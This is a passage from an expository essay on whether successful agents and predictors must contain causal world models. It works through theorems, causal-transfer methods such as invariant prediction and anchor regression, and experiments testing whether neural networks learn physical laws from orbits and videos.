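These proofs require the agent to do well on every goal in a large set. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showed that good average performance is enough, even if the agent acts partly at random. His agent bets on whether an event will happen. If the event's probability is ½ + m or ½ − m, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its success rate falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction

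w × 4m ÷ (1 + 2m)

If an agent bets wrongly a fraction w of the time on an event with probability 0.8, its shortfall is 0.75w, so a 3% shortfall means it bets wrongly 4% of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, the same shortfall means it bets wrongly 77% of the time. Good average performance therefore requires an agent to get lopsided bets mostly right but allows frequent errors on nearly even ones.

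Nayebi also allowed for agents that see only part of their environment, as did *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). For such agents, simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. To find the probability itself, an observer has to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds until the agent switches.

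These methods recover the effects of interventions, but generally not counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently. Nayebi's proof uses two tiny systems, which can be pictured as two versions of a lamp with two buttons and a mechanism that tosses a hidden coin before each press. In the first version, either button lights the lamp when the coin shows heads. In the second, the left button lights it on heads and the right button lights it on tails. Each button works half the time in both versions, so no number of presses would distinguish them. But if someone presses the left button and the lamp lights, the right button would also have lit it in the first version and would not have in the second. Someone who only wants to light the lamp doesn't need to know this, but a court deciding whether a patient would have survived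 without a certain drug has to answer a question of this kind.

At the other extreme is an agent with a single goal in a single, unchanging environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much its behaviour reveals. In an environment with n states and m possible actions in each, the agent's policy is a list of which action to take in each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, each policy is the best one in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is best therefore provides exactly

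n × log₂ m bits

of information. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, enough to pick out one policy from about a million. Describing the environment itself takes 360 separate probabilities. An agent can thus be perfect at one task and know only a small part of how its world works.

### Two older theorems

People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's Good Regulator theorem as proof that successful control requires a model, but the theorem is much weaker than the title of their 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by how little the outcome varies, and proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. A ferry company that cancels every sailing meets both conditions, because its outcome never varies and it always responds to a given kind of weather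 in the same way. It therefore counts as a "model" of the weather, even though its response contains no information about the weather.

John Wentworth, who gave the gearbox example, repaired the theorem by making the regulator's task harder. In his version, the regulator receives some information about the system, has to summarise it, and only later learns which of many goals it must pursue. If the goals are varied enough, the summary must keep everything the information reveals about the system's state. For example, a company that might later have to run ferries, insure boats or sell umbrellas would need to keep the weather forecast. Wentworth's argument depends on the variety of the tasks, as do the later proofs about agents with many goals.

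The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, is about data rather than behaviour. The hierarchy separates questions about what one observes, what happens if one intervenes, and what would have happened otherwise. The theorem shows that, for almost all systems, observations alone are not enough to answer every question about interventions. For example, the record of dial readings and storms fits three different causal models.

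Richens and Everitt point out that this does not by itself prove that good decisions need a causal model. Answering every causal question is much harder than making good choices, so an agent might make good choices without being able to answer them all. Their own theorem proves that agents that cope with every local intervention do need a causal model. Together, the two results limit what anyone can learn from passive records. A method that has only the record of dial readings and storms cannot determine whether the ferry company should sail on days when someone forces the needle low, because the right choice depends on whether the dial causes storms. It also needs outside knowledge, such as how a barometer works.

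Such knowledge need not be a complete causal diagram. Richens and Everitt note that the theory of transport assumes all of a researcher's background knowledge takes the form of causal diagrams. They add that machine-learning methods rely on many other assumptions, which may be good enough for many practical tasks.

### Does the agent store the model?

None of these proofs involves looking inside the agent. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* therefore calls the phrase "world model" misleading, because it suggests that the agent consults a distinct internal representation of the world. The essay compares the result with a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If a person's choices among gambles obey certain consistency rules, an observer can calculate a number for each outcome such that the person seems to be maximising the expected value of those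 numbers, but the person need not have the numbers in their head.

This objection is right. The ferry company could keep a handbook with the entry "if the plan is to force the pressure low with probability q and otherwise prevent a storm, cancel when q is above 0.714". The handbook doesn't contain the number 0.70, though anyone who knows the payoffs can calculate it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, notes that Richens and Everitt's theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model. It adds that the extraction method needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent, and lists the recovery of models from behaviour as an open problem.

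Nayebi's work comes closer to a claim about an agent's internal state. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but require opposite bets, and one bet is clearly better in each case. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories must make the same bet, so it will do badly after at least one of them. A successful agent's memory must therefore differ between the two, but the difference could take any form.

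Limited memory is also a practical reason to expect something like a causal model in an agent that copes with very many changes. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions, counting the one that leaves it alone, so eight such variables allow 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, not counting mixtures. If no variable has more than two direct causes, a causal model of all eight needs at most 32 probabilities. A table with an entry for every combination would be far longer than this model, which is enough to calculate every entry. The theorems do not assume limited memory, and the argument loses its force when an agent faces only a few changes, because the table is then short.

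## Do models built on causes predict better in new settings?

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns agents that cope with every local intervention. Most people who make predictions have an easier task. They have records from some settings, such as a few hospitals or regions, and want to predict an outcome in a new one. They must decide which recorded variables to use, and another theorem supports using only the causes of the outcome.

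Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) proved a general result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. If the outcome Y depends on a certain set of variables in the same way in every setting, while everything else can change without limit, then the predictor that uses only that set has the smallest worst-case error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome). If the settings differ only because of interventions on variables other than Y, the direct causes of Y are such a set.

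### A cause and a proxy

Let Y be the severity of a patient's illness, X1 the patient's exposure to whatever causes it, and X2 the result of a laboratory test. Severity depends on exposure, and the test result depends on severity:

Y = X1 + e

X2 = Y + u

Here e and u are independent random disturbances with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.25. The test result is a proxy, since changing it would not change the illness.

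The causal predictor predicts that Y equals X1, and its error is the variance of e, which is 1. A doctor who also uses the test can reduce the error to 0.2. The difference X2 − X1 equals e + u, and e accounts for 1/1.25 = 80% of its variance. The best prediction is therefore X1 + 0.8 × (X2 − X1), and its error is 0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.2.

Now suppose that another hospital's machine reads m units too high. The causal predictor's error is still 1. The predictor that uses the test is wrong by a further 0.8m, so its error is

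0.2 + 0.64m²

With m = 0.5 this is 0.36, and with m = 3 it is 5.96. It reaches 1 when m is about 1.12, so the fault has to be more than twice the standard deviation of the machine's ordinary random error, which is 0.5, before the doctor would do better to ignore the test.

No predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal one. If the machine at some hospital were broken and printed random numbers, exposure would be the only useful information, and no predictor could get its error below 1. The causal predictor's error never exceeds 1.

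This guarantee requires Y to respond to its causes in the same way in the new setting, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call a strong assumption that nobody can check on the old data. Suppose the new hospital treats a more aggressive strain, which makes every patient's illness k units more severe. The causal predictor does not account for the strain, so its error rises to 1 + k². The test result rises with the severity, so the error of the predictor that uses it is only 0.2 + 0.04k². With k = 2, the errors are 5 and 0.36. Using only causes protects against a faulty test but leaves the predictor more exposed to a change in the illness, so the better choice depends on which of these is more likely to change, and by how much.

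### Finding the stable variables

People often don't know which variables are causes. In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published a method for finding them, called invariant causal prediction. As Bühlmann explains in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), the researcher tests, for each possible subset of the variables, whether the outcome Y depends on that subset in the same way in all the observed settings. The method keeps only the variables that appear in every subset that passes. If the tests have a 5% error rate and the settings do not affect Y directly, there is at least a 95% chance that all the variables it keeps are direct causes of Y.

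The list can be empty. Suppose the researcher has data from one hospital with an accurate machine and another whose machine reads 3 units too high. Exposure alone passes the test, and every subset that includes the laboratory result fails. But if patients at the two hospitals had the same exposure, their illnesses are equally severe, so the empty subset also passes and the list is empty. To identify exposure as a cause, the researcher needs hospitals where exposure differs.

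Meinshausen and his colleagues tried the method on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They held back some of these strains, inferred causes from the rest of the data, and predicted which deletions would strongly affect which other genes. The method found only eight statistically significant effects, six of which were real. When they ranked the most promising candidates, the first five were all correct. A related method, also based on invariance, had some success too, but the others they tried did no better than guessing. Causal methods should have their greatest advantage in this kind of prediction, because deleting a gene for the first time is an intervention.

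Testing subsets of variables does not work for images, because a single pixel is not a meaningful cause of anything. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which trains a model to transform its inputs so that the same final prediction rule is best in every training setting. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) describes related methods, including some that push a model's error to be the same in every setting. At the two hospitals, the causal predictor's error is 1 at both, while the predictor that uses the test has errors of 0.2 and 5.96, so a penalty on the difference favours the causal one. But a useless predictor can also have the same error everywhere. When Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared such methods on seven image datasets in 2020, none consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

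### Sixteen tests on ordinary records

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether leaving out non-causal variables helps models predict in new settings (*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*). They used 16 prediction tasks based on records about people, each with a natural change of setting. In one, they trained models to predict diabetes from survey answers by white Americans and tested them on other Americans. In another, they trained models to predict income in the other regions of the United States and tested them on New England.

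They sorted the variables by reading the research on each subject, and a medical practitioner advised them on the hospital data. They counted a variable as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A broader group, "arguably causal", also included variables that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome might affect them too. For diabetes, they classed sex, education and former smoking as causal. Weight, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure as an effect of diabetes. They did the same with having health insurance, because the illness is expensive.

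| Task | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 26 | 19 | 6 |
| Income above $56,000 | 24 | 16 | 5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | 55 | 37 | 9 |
| Death of an intensive-care patient | 7,492 | 1,446 | 6 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable were more accurate than models that used only causal ones, in both the original and new settings. Some of the differences were within the margin of error, but the causal models were never clearly more accurate. Models that used the arguably causal variables also did better than those that used only the causal ones. Effects of the outcome were poor predictors alone, but adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new setting. Nastl and Hardt also tried invariant risk minimization and a method that equalises errors on the eight tasks with enough training settings. Both were less accurate than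 ordinary models that used every variable.

These results are consistent with the theorem because the tasks did not meet its conditions. The lists of causes were incomplete, since no survey records everything that leads to diabetes. When an unrecorded cause is more common in the new setting, it acts like the aggressive strain in the hospital example, and the effects of the illness then provide information that the recorded causes lack. *When Shift Happens* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that hidden factors influence both the variables and the outcome.

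The shifts were probably also too mild. In the hospital example, the proxy has to shift a lot before ignoring it improves predictions, and regions of the United States may not differ that much. If a new region has the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcomes, the best predictor in the original region is also the best in the new one.

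Mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole result, although Nastl and Hardt relied on judgement to label the variables. Their strict causal group excluded many real causes, and in several tasks the models built on it did little better than always predicting the more common outcome. But the broader group probably contained nearly all the causes in the data, and models built on it did no better than models that used every variable. The conclusion also held when they removed single variables from the strict group or added single variables to the broader one.

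A model's users can create a larger shift themselves. Nastl and Hardt mention a study of pneumonia patients in 78 American hospitals, in which researchers looked for low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. In the records, patients with asthma were less likely to die than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Asthma reliably predicts survival as long as hospitals keep doing this. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, it would remove the treatment that kept their risk low.

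### Newer evidence

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that discarding variables makes predictions less accurate. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that predicts outcomes for intensive-care patients using only the variables it identifies as causes. In one test, the model was trained on patients admitted before 2014 and applied to later ones. Overall, a version that received all the variables predicted better than the causal version.

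*CAFE* (2026) reports more favourable results for causal methods. It describes a program that uses an estimate of the causal structure to guide how it builds new variables from the recorded ones. Its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. Models using variables built from correlations by another program did worse than models using the unprocessed data in two of these three tests. These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's because CAFE used the causal estimate only to influence which new variables it built, not to discard every variable that isn't a cause.

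A model can also predict well in new settings without using any causes. In 2013, Steve Horvath published a formula that estimates people's age from chemical marks on their DNA. It works for many tissues and for people outside its training data, though less well for some ethnic groups. Nothing in the body causes someone's date of birth, so a model restricted to causes would have no bodily measurements to use. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* that the formula's reliability does not show that the marks cause ageing. There is little evidence that they do, so a drug that changed the marks might lower the formula's age estimate without slowing ageing.

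In practice, people often have a few known outcomes from the new setting, which makes prediction there much easier. Ten patients of known severity are enough to estimate how far off the new hospital's machine is and to reduce the error of the predictor that uses the test to about 0.22, however large the fault. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) studied what causal knowledge can add in this situation in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* In their analysis, they use causal knowledge to get a short list of candidate predictors, all trained on the old data, and use the few new cases to choose among them.

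They proved that the number of new cases any method needs to choose reliably grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the errors of the best candidate and the next best. If the machine reads 1.2 units too high, for example, the two original predictors have errors of 1 and 1.12, and a few patients are not enough to tell which is better. At 3 units, the errors are 1 and 5.96, so a few patients are enough. Larger shifts produce larger gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new setting is very different.

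### When the correct model predicts worse

A correct model can predict badly even when the setting stays the same, because its parameters have to be estimated from data. Leaving out a real cause makes the model wrong, but including it adds error from estimating its effect. Shmueli describes this trade-off in "To Explain or to Predict?"

Suppose that salt raises blood pressure by 1 unit for each standard deviation of salt intake, and that everything else makes people's pressure vary with a standard deviation of 15. A model without salt has 1² = 1 added to its squared error. A researcher with data on 100 people can estimate the effect of salt with a standard error of 15/√100 = 1.5, so including salt adds 1.5² = 2.25. The researcher should leave it out. With 1,000 people, including it adds only 0.225, and salt belongs in the model. In general, with n observations and noise σ, an effect smaller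 than about

σ/√n

is better left out. The threshold is higher if the variable closely tracks another one in the model, which already does most of its work. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, it is 2.3 times as high. Someone who knew the effect of salt from a much larger study could include it at no cost, so the problem is the estimate and not the causal claim.

By the same arithmetic, when data are plentiful, including an unnecessary variable does less harm than leaving out a needed one. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, simulated 3,450 tables with 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 columns. For each table, they knew the smallest set of columns that contains all the information about the outcome: its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other causes of those effects. Restricting the model to this set reduced the median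 error by 35% for a simple regression that normally uses every column, but by only 2% for one that drops weak columns automatically. When they had to estimate the set from the data, the restricted models rarely beat those that used every column. They found that each unnecessary column adds only about σ²/n to the squared error, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of rows, whereas leaving out a needed column adds error that more data cannot remove.

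Ecologists have argued over the claim that a method with no equations can forecast better than the correct mechanistic model. In *Model-Free Forecasting Outperforms the Correct Mechanistic Model for Simulated and Experimental Data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated animal populations using four known models, then fitted the same equations to the noisy results and used them to forecast. They compared these forecasts with those of a method that finds past stretches similar to the most recent one and uses what happened next. The method without equations gave the best short-term forecasts, and it also did well on seven laboratory populations of flour beetles. The fitted equations often had parameter values far from the true ones.

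Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does Model-Free Forecasting Really Outperform the True Model?*, replied that the true model had forecast worse because of the procedure used to fit it. That procedure gives biased estimates when a population's changes are chaotic, and a simple modification removed the bias and reversed the result. A standard population model illustrates the problem. If x is the population as a share of its maximum, the next generation is r × x × (1 − x). Starting from 0.4, the tenth generation is 0.39 if r is 3.80 and 0.18 if r is 3.81. A procedure that compares long simulated histories with the record can therefore reject a value of r that is almost exactly right. Over a single generation from the same starting population, the results for the two values of r differ by at most 0.0025.

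Perretti and his colleagues answered that the true model is a myth, since nobody has it for a real population. Hartig and Dormann were right that the correct equations lost in the simulations because of how Perretti's group had fitted them. But Perretti's group also had a practical point. An ecologist who knows the form of the equations still has to estimate their parameters, and ordinary methods can fail at that without any obvious warning.

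### Assumptions weaker than a mechanism

Between using only causes and using everything, there are intermediate choices. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed one that requires no list of causes. The researcher records a variable that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital or the date, and calls it the anchor. The method splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor explains, such as predictions that are always too high at one hospital, and the remainder. It then minimises

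remainder + γ × part explained by the anchor

Anchor regression with γ set to 1 is ordinary least squares. A very large γ removes systematic error linked to the anchor, and this can recover the causal predictor if the anchor affects Y only through the recorded variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, for a given γ, the method has the smallest worst-case error over all shifts of the same kind as those in the data, with a variance up to γ times as large.

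Suppose the data come from two hospitals, one whose machine reads 1 unit too high and one whose machine reads 1 unit too low. The method predicts X1 + (X2 − X1)/(1.25 + γ). Its errors at a third hospital depend on how far off that hospital's machine is.

| Predictor | Accurate machine | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to accurate machines only (fraction 0.80) | 0.20 | 0.84 | 2.76 | 64.2 |
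| γ = 1, ordinary least squares (0.44) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 20.1 |
| γ = 4 (0.19) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 4.29 |
| Causes only (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 4, the predictor is more accurate than the causal one until the machine is off by about 3 units. A hospital that expects faults of ordinary size would choose a similar predictor, while one that expects faults that could be any size would use only the cause.

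Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested anchor regression on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicting rentals from the weather with the day as the anchor. With a suitable γ, the 90th percentile of daily error was about 10% lower than with least squares. Large values of γ slightly increased the error on days that were already predicted well. They chose γ by testing on held-out days, which works only if future days vary in much the same way as past ones.

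Other methods make predictions for input values beyond the observed range. Statisticians usually write Y = g(X) + η, a smooth function plus noise. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) instead assumes Y = g(X + η), where the noise is added to the input. A drug trial is a natural example if patients given the same dose absorb different amounts.

Suppose the response to an absorbed dose x is x²/2, the absorbed amount varies symmetrically around the nominal dose with a standard deviation of 1, and the trial tests doses up to 2. The researchers know only that the absorbed amount varies symmetrically around the nominal dose and that the response always increases with the absorbed dose. The median response at dose 1 is 0.5. At dose 2, about 16% of patients respond less than that, so a patient at the 16th percentile must have absorbed 1 unit less than the nominal dose. By symmetry, a patient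 at the 84th percentile absorbed 1 unit more. That patient's response is 4.5, which is therefore the median response to a dose of 3, although nobody in the trial received that dose. If the variation were in the response instead of the absorbed dose, the spread at dose 2 would contain no information about dose 3.

Shen and Meinshausen's method fits a neural network to the whole distribution of outcomes, which holds information that the average alone would lose. They compared it with other methods on 590 problems from real data, always testing beyond the range used for fitting. Its error was more than twice that of the best method in 3% of the problems, compared with 11% for linear regression and 25% for an ordinary neural network. For nearly every pair of variables, they predicted each from the other, so their assumption about the noise can't have been exactly right every time. On air-pollution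 data, the method's predictions were excellent for some distance beyond the observed range but then drifted away from the truth.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) extends the idea to inputs that have never occurred together. Under its model, trials of two drugs given separately can determine the response to both together, for any pair of doses within the ranges tested. This does not hold in the usual models, where the noise enters after the function is applied.

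## Do learned predictors discover the laws behind their data?

Anchor regression and engression can predict outside the observed data because a person has supplied a suitable assumption. A more ambitious hope is that a neural network trained only to predict will learn the law that produced its data, much as Newton's law followed Kepler's description of planetary orbits. This is often hard to check with data from nature, so researchers test the idea in simulated worlds whose laws they wrote themselves.

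### Good orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets that obey Newton's law of gravity. They wrote each system's positions as one long sequence and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with 109 million parameters to predict what came next. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R²). When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

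These forecasts do not show whether the network contains Newton's law. The simulated planets do not pull on one another, so every orbit is an ellipse, and Kepler's laws would forecast it as well as Newton's law would.

Vafa and colleagues tested the network's inductive bias, meaning how it tends to fill in cases its examples leave open. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its present state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The researchers made up 100 small tasks whose correct answers depended only on the state, and briefly retrained a copy of the network on 100 examples of each. If the network sorted orbits by state, two orbits in nearly the same state should get similar answers on every task. But such orbits often got different answers, and orbits in very different states got similar ones.

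An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a network can predict well without tracking the whole state of the game. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed a legal next move. When Vafa and colleagues retrained them to reproduce the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The original training rewarded only predicting the next move, so the networks could do well without tracking details of the board that didn't affect which moves were legal.

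The researchers also tested the solar-system network on force, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². They retrained it on known forces and had it predict others. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. When the researchers instead predicted each force from the two most similar known cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's formula from those predictions every time.

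This comparison favours the simpler method, because a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the orbit does not reveal m₂. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. Only the distance changes within a system, so one known force is enough to work out the others with Newton's law, yet the network still failed. But the five formulas do not show that the network had learned five definite laws. A formula search always returns a formula, and it will probably return a different one for each sample if the predictions follow no simple law.

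In a smaller experiment, three commercial language models from 2025 also did poorly. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. The test covered only five solar systems, and companies have since released much stronger models.

### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than any other two. Even after training, the network's internal codes matched the true coordinates only approximately (R² of about 0.86). A network that represents positions this roughly will have trouble calculating a force that depends on distance.

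Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But because each predicted position became an input for the next, the errors grew until some planets fell into the star or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable.

They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Two are enough for Newton's law if the star's mass is known, because

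next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between positions. Take a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star with GM = 1, recorded every 0.2 time units. If its current position is (1, 0), its previous one was (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199), but it actually reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.04 is the acceleration, 1, times 0.2². A network that sees only two positions must therefore calculate something equivalent to the force to predict the third accurately.

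To see what the networks represented, Liu and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of each network's internal values reproduced the force and the measurements of the ellipse.

| Positions the network can use | Fit to the force (R²) | Fit to the ellipse (R²) | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The network that fitted ellipses forecast the orbits better because it was less sensitive to small errors in the positions. If each position in the circular orbit is wrong by about 0.001, the speed calculated from two positions is typically wrong by about 0.7%, which changes the size and period of the predicted orbit. After 50 steps, or about one and a half orbits, the planet's predicted position is off by about a fifth of its distance from the star. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out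 most of this error.

Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has found the force could handle radically new cases, but they did not test this. Whether they are right probably depends on what is new. If a passing star knocked the planet into another orbit, the two-position network could carry on from the latest positions, while an ellipse fitted to positions from before and after the knock would be wrong. But doubling the star's mass would make the two-position network's predictions wrong, because GM was 1 in all their simulations and two positions are not enough to determine the star's mass. Three positions are enough, so a network that used three could in principle adjust. Vafa's simulated stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's mass, so two positions would not have been enough for them.

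### Balls on video

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that generate video. In the simplest videos, a ball moved at constant speed, and the network had to generate the remaining frames from the first three. After training on 3 million videos, its average velocity error was 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the 0.010 error of the measuring method itself. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and larger networks and more data did not reliably reduce it.

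A network trained only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4) tended to speed up or slow down balls of medium speed until they resembled those in the training videos. Networks trained with a narrower gap between the speeds usually got the medium speeds right. Another network, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this kind. Kang and colleagues concluded that the networks imitate the most similar training example, with colour mattering most to similarity, followed by size, speed and shape.

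The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar things. In another set of videos, four kinds of object, chosen from eight, fell and collided, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues held back ten of these for testing. Human judges found that 67% of the videos generated for those ten broke the laws of physics when the network had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The range of combinations in training mattered more than the amount of data, as we would expect from a method that fills in between examples.

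Kang's networks were small and learned from simple animations, but much larger commercial generators also break physical laws. For *Motion Without State* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues made more than 5,000 videos with nine generators, including the recent Seedance 2.0 and Wan 3.0. In one test, a ball rolled towards a barrier higher than its starting point. It crossed in 43 of 49 videos, which conservation of energy makes impossible. On wavy tracks the ball's speed changed plausibly with the slope, but on a long, even slope it hardly accelerated. The generators reproduced how a ball moves on a given bit of track without accounting for the energy it had gained. *Apple-π* (2026) also found that video models do worse when the result of one physical law becomes the starting point for another.

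The strength of gravity in these videos depended on their length. The generators generally stretched an event to fill the clip, so a fall took longer in a longer video. The acceleration needed to fall a given distance is proportional to 1/time², so stretching a fall from 3 to 8 seconds would reduce it by a factor of (8/3)², or about 7.1. Li and colleagues measured apparent gravity 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in 3-second clips as in 8-second ones.

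In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prompted video generators for different strengths of gravity and measured the curve of a thrown ball. With one of the three open generators they tested, the ball followed a smooth curve, but its acceleration depended mostly on the random seed, which sets each video's starting noise, and hardly at all on the gravity requested. Another generator made balls bounce almost perfectly whatever bounciness the prompt specified, although the researchers could measure only a quarter of its clips. Neither result fits the idea that the generators copy the nearest familiar case or always return to one default. A single video of this kind can look as if it follows a law, and only a series of videos with different requests shows that the law's constant is arbitrary.

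### Searching for the equation

Researchers can also make the search for a formula part of the method. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues started with 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a neural network that calculates an interaction for each pair of bodies. To get a body's acceleration, the network adds up the interactions acting on it and divides the total by a number specific to that body. Training adjusted these numbers along with the rest of the network, and they turned out to be estimates of the masses.

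Symbolic regression on the interactions then gave Newton's law of gravity. The search favoured short formulas, because a long enough formula can fit almost anything. Lemos and colleagues estimated the masses again using the formula, and the new estimates matched the known values almost perfectly. The formula also predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network it came from.

This success depended on the physics the researchers built in. Dividing by a mass applies Newton's second law, and they made the interactions within each pair equal and opposite, which is his third. Vafa's transformer had none of this structure. The positions were also unusually clean, because they came from NASA tables calculated from a theory of gravity fitted to observations. That theory includes Einstein's corrections, but they are far too small to show up in such a fit, so the search still returned Newton's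 formula.

*SymbolicLM* (2026) describes a language model trained to propose formulas directly from data, without a special network for each problem. It found the exact form, apart from numerical constants, for 58% of the cases in a standard test based on equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. These formulas are well known and most are short, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method would do on an undiscovered law.

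### Does the model need the right form?

Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, argues that a model can predict accurately, within a chosen tolerance, outside the range of inputs used to fit it only if two conditions hold. Its form must be able to match that of the equation that generated the data, and the data must be enough to determine its parameters. A straight line fitted to data from a parabola meets the second condition but not the first, so the data determine its slope but it predicts badly outside their range. Neural networks usually fail the second condition as well. When Rowan trained ten networks on the same noiseless data from different initial parameters, their predictions agreed inside the range of the data and diverged outside it.

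His main example is an equation for a mixture that separates into two phases:

κ∇²u + σu(1 − u²) + f = 0

Here u describes the mixture at each point, f is what someone adds there, and κ and σ are constants to be estimated. The term with ∇² spreads out differences between neighbouring points. Rowan simulated data from this equation and fitted four kinds of model.

| What the modeller supplies | Outside the training range |
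|---|---|
| The equation, with κ and σ unknown | accurate |
| A list of nine terms that might appear in the equation | accurate |
| A differential equation with a neural network in place of its terms | wrong |
| A neural network that goes straight from f to u | wrong, but less so |

The last two rows are surprising because the network inside a differential equation did worse despite having more of the right structure.

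Rowan says he can't see how to prove his claim, but he argues that a model of the wrong form would need extraordinary luck to be right where it has no data. Kang's results support him. Constant speed is one of the simplest laws, but a network trained on 3 million videos of it failed outside its training range, because nothing in the network's form favoured constant speed over other rules that fit the same videos. Someone who assumed that the later speed is a straight-line function of the earlier one could have found the rule from two videos.

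The claim is too strong as a strict rule, though, even by Rowan's own definition. Galileo's rule for the pendulum has the wrong form, but someone who had timed only swings of up to 10 degrees could use it up to about 23 degrees with an error of less than 1%. Newton's law also has the wrong form by the standard of general relativity, yet it led astronomers to Neptune. A model of the wrong form can work well beyond its data if the error grows slowly. This isn't luck when there is a reason for the slow growth, as there is for small swings.

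Rowan also writes that generalisation is "hard-coded" and that no amount of data can teach it, but his second model shows that this is only partly true. Its list of nine terms allows 511 combinations, and fitting to the data selected the right one. Lemos and colleagues did not supply the form of the gravitational force either. In both cases people chose which formulas to consider, preferred the simple ones, and used the data to select one. The method fails if the right term is missing from the list, and a good fit inside the training range may not reveal the omission.

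## Can forecasts that lack the equations go beyond the record?

Rowan fitted his networks to small simulated problems. Weather forecasting is a much larger test, in which models with and without the equations now forecast the same weather every day.

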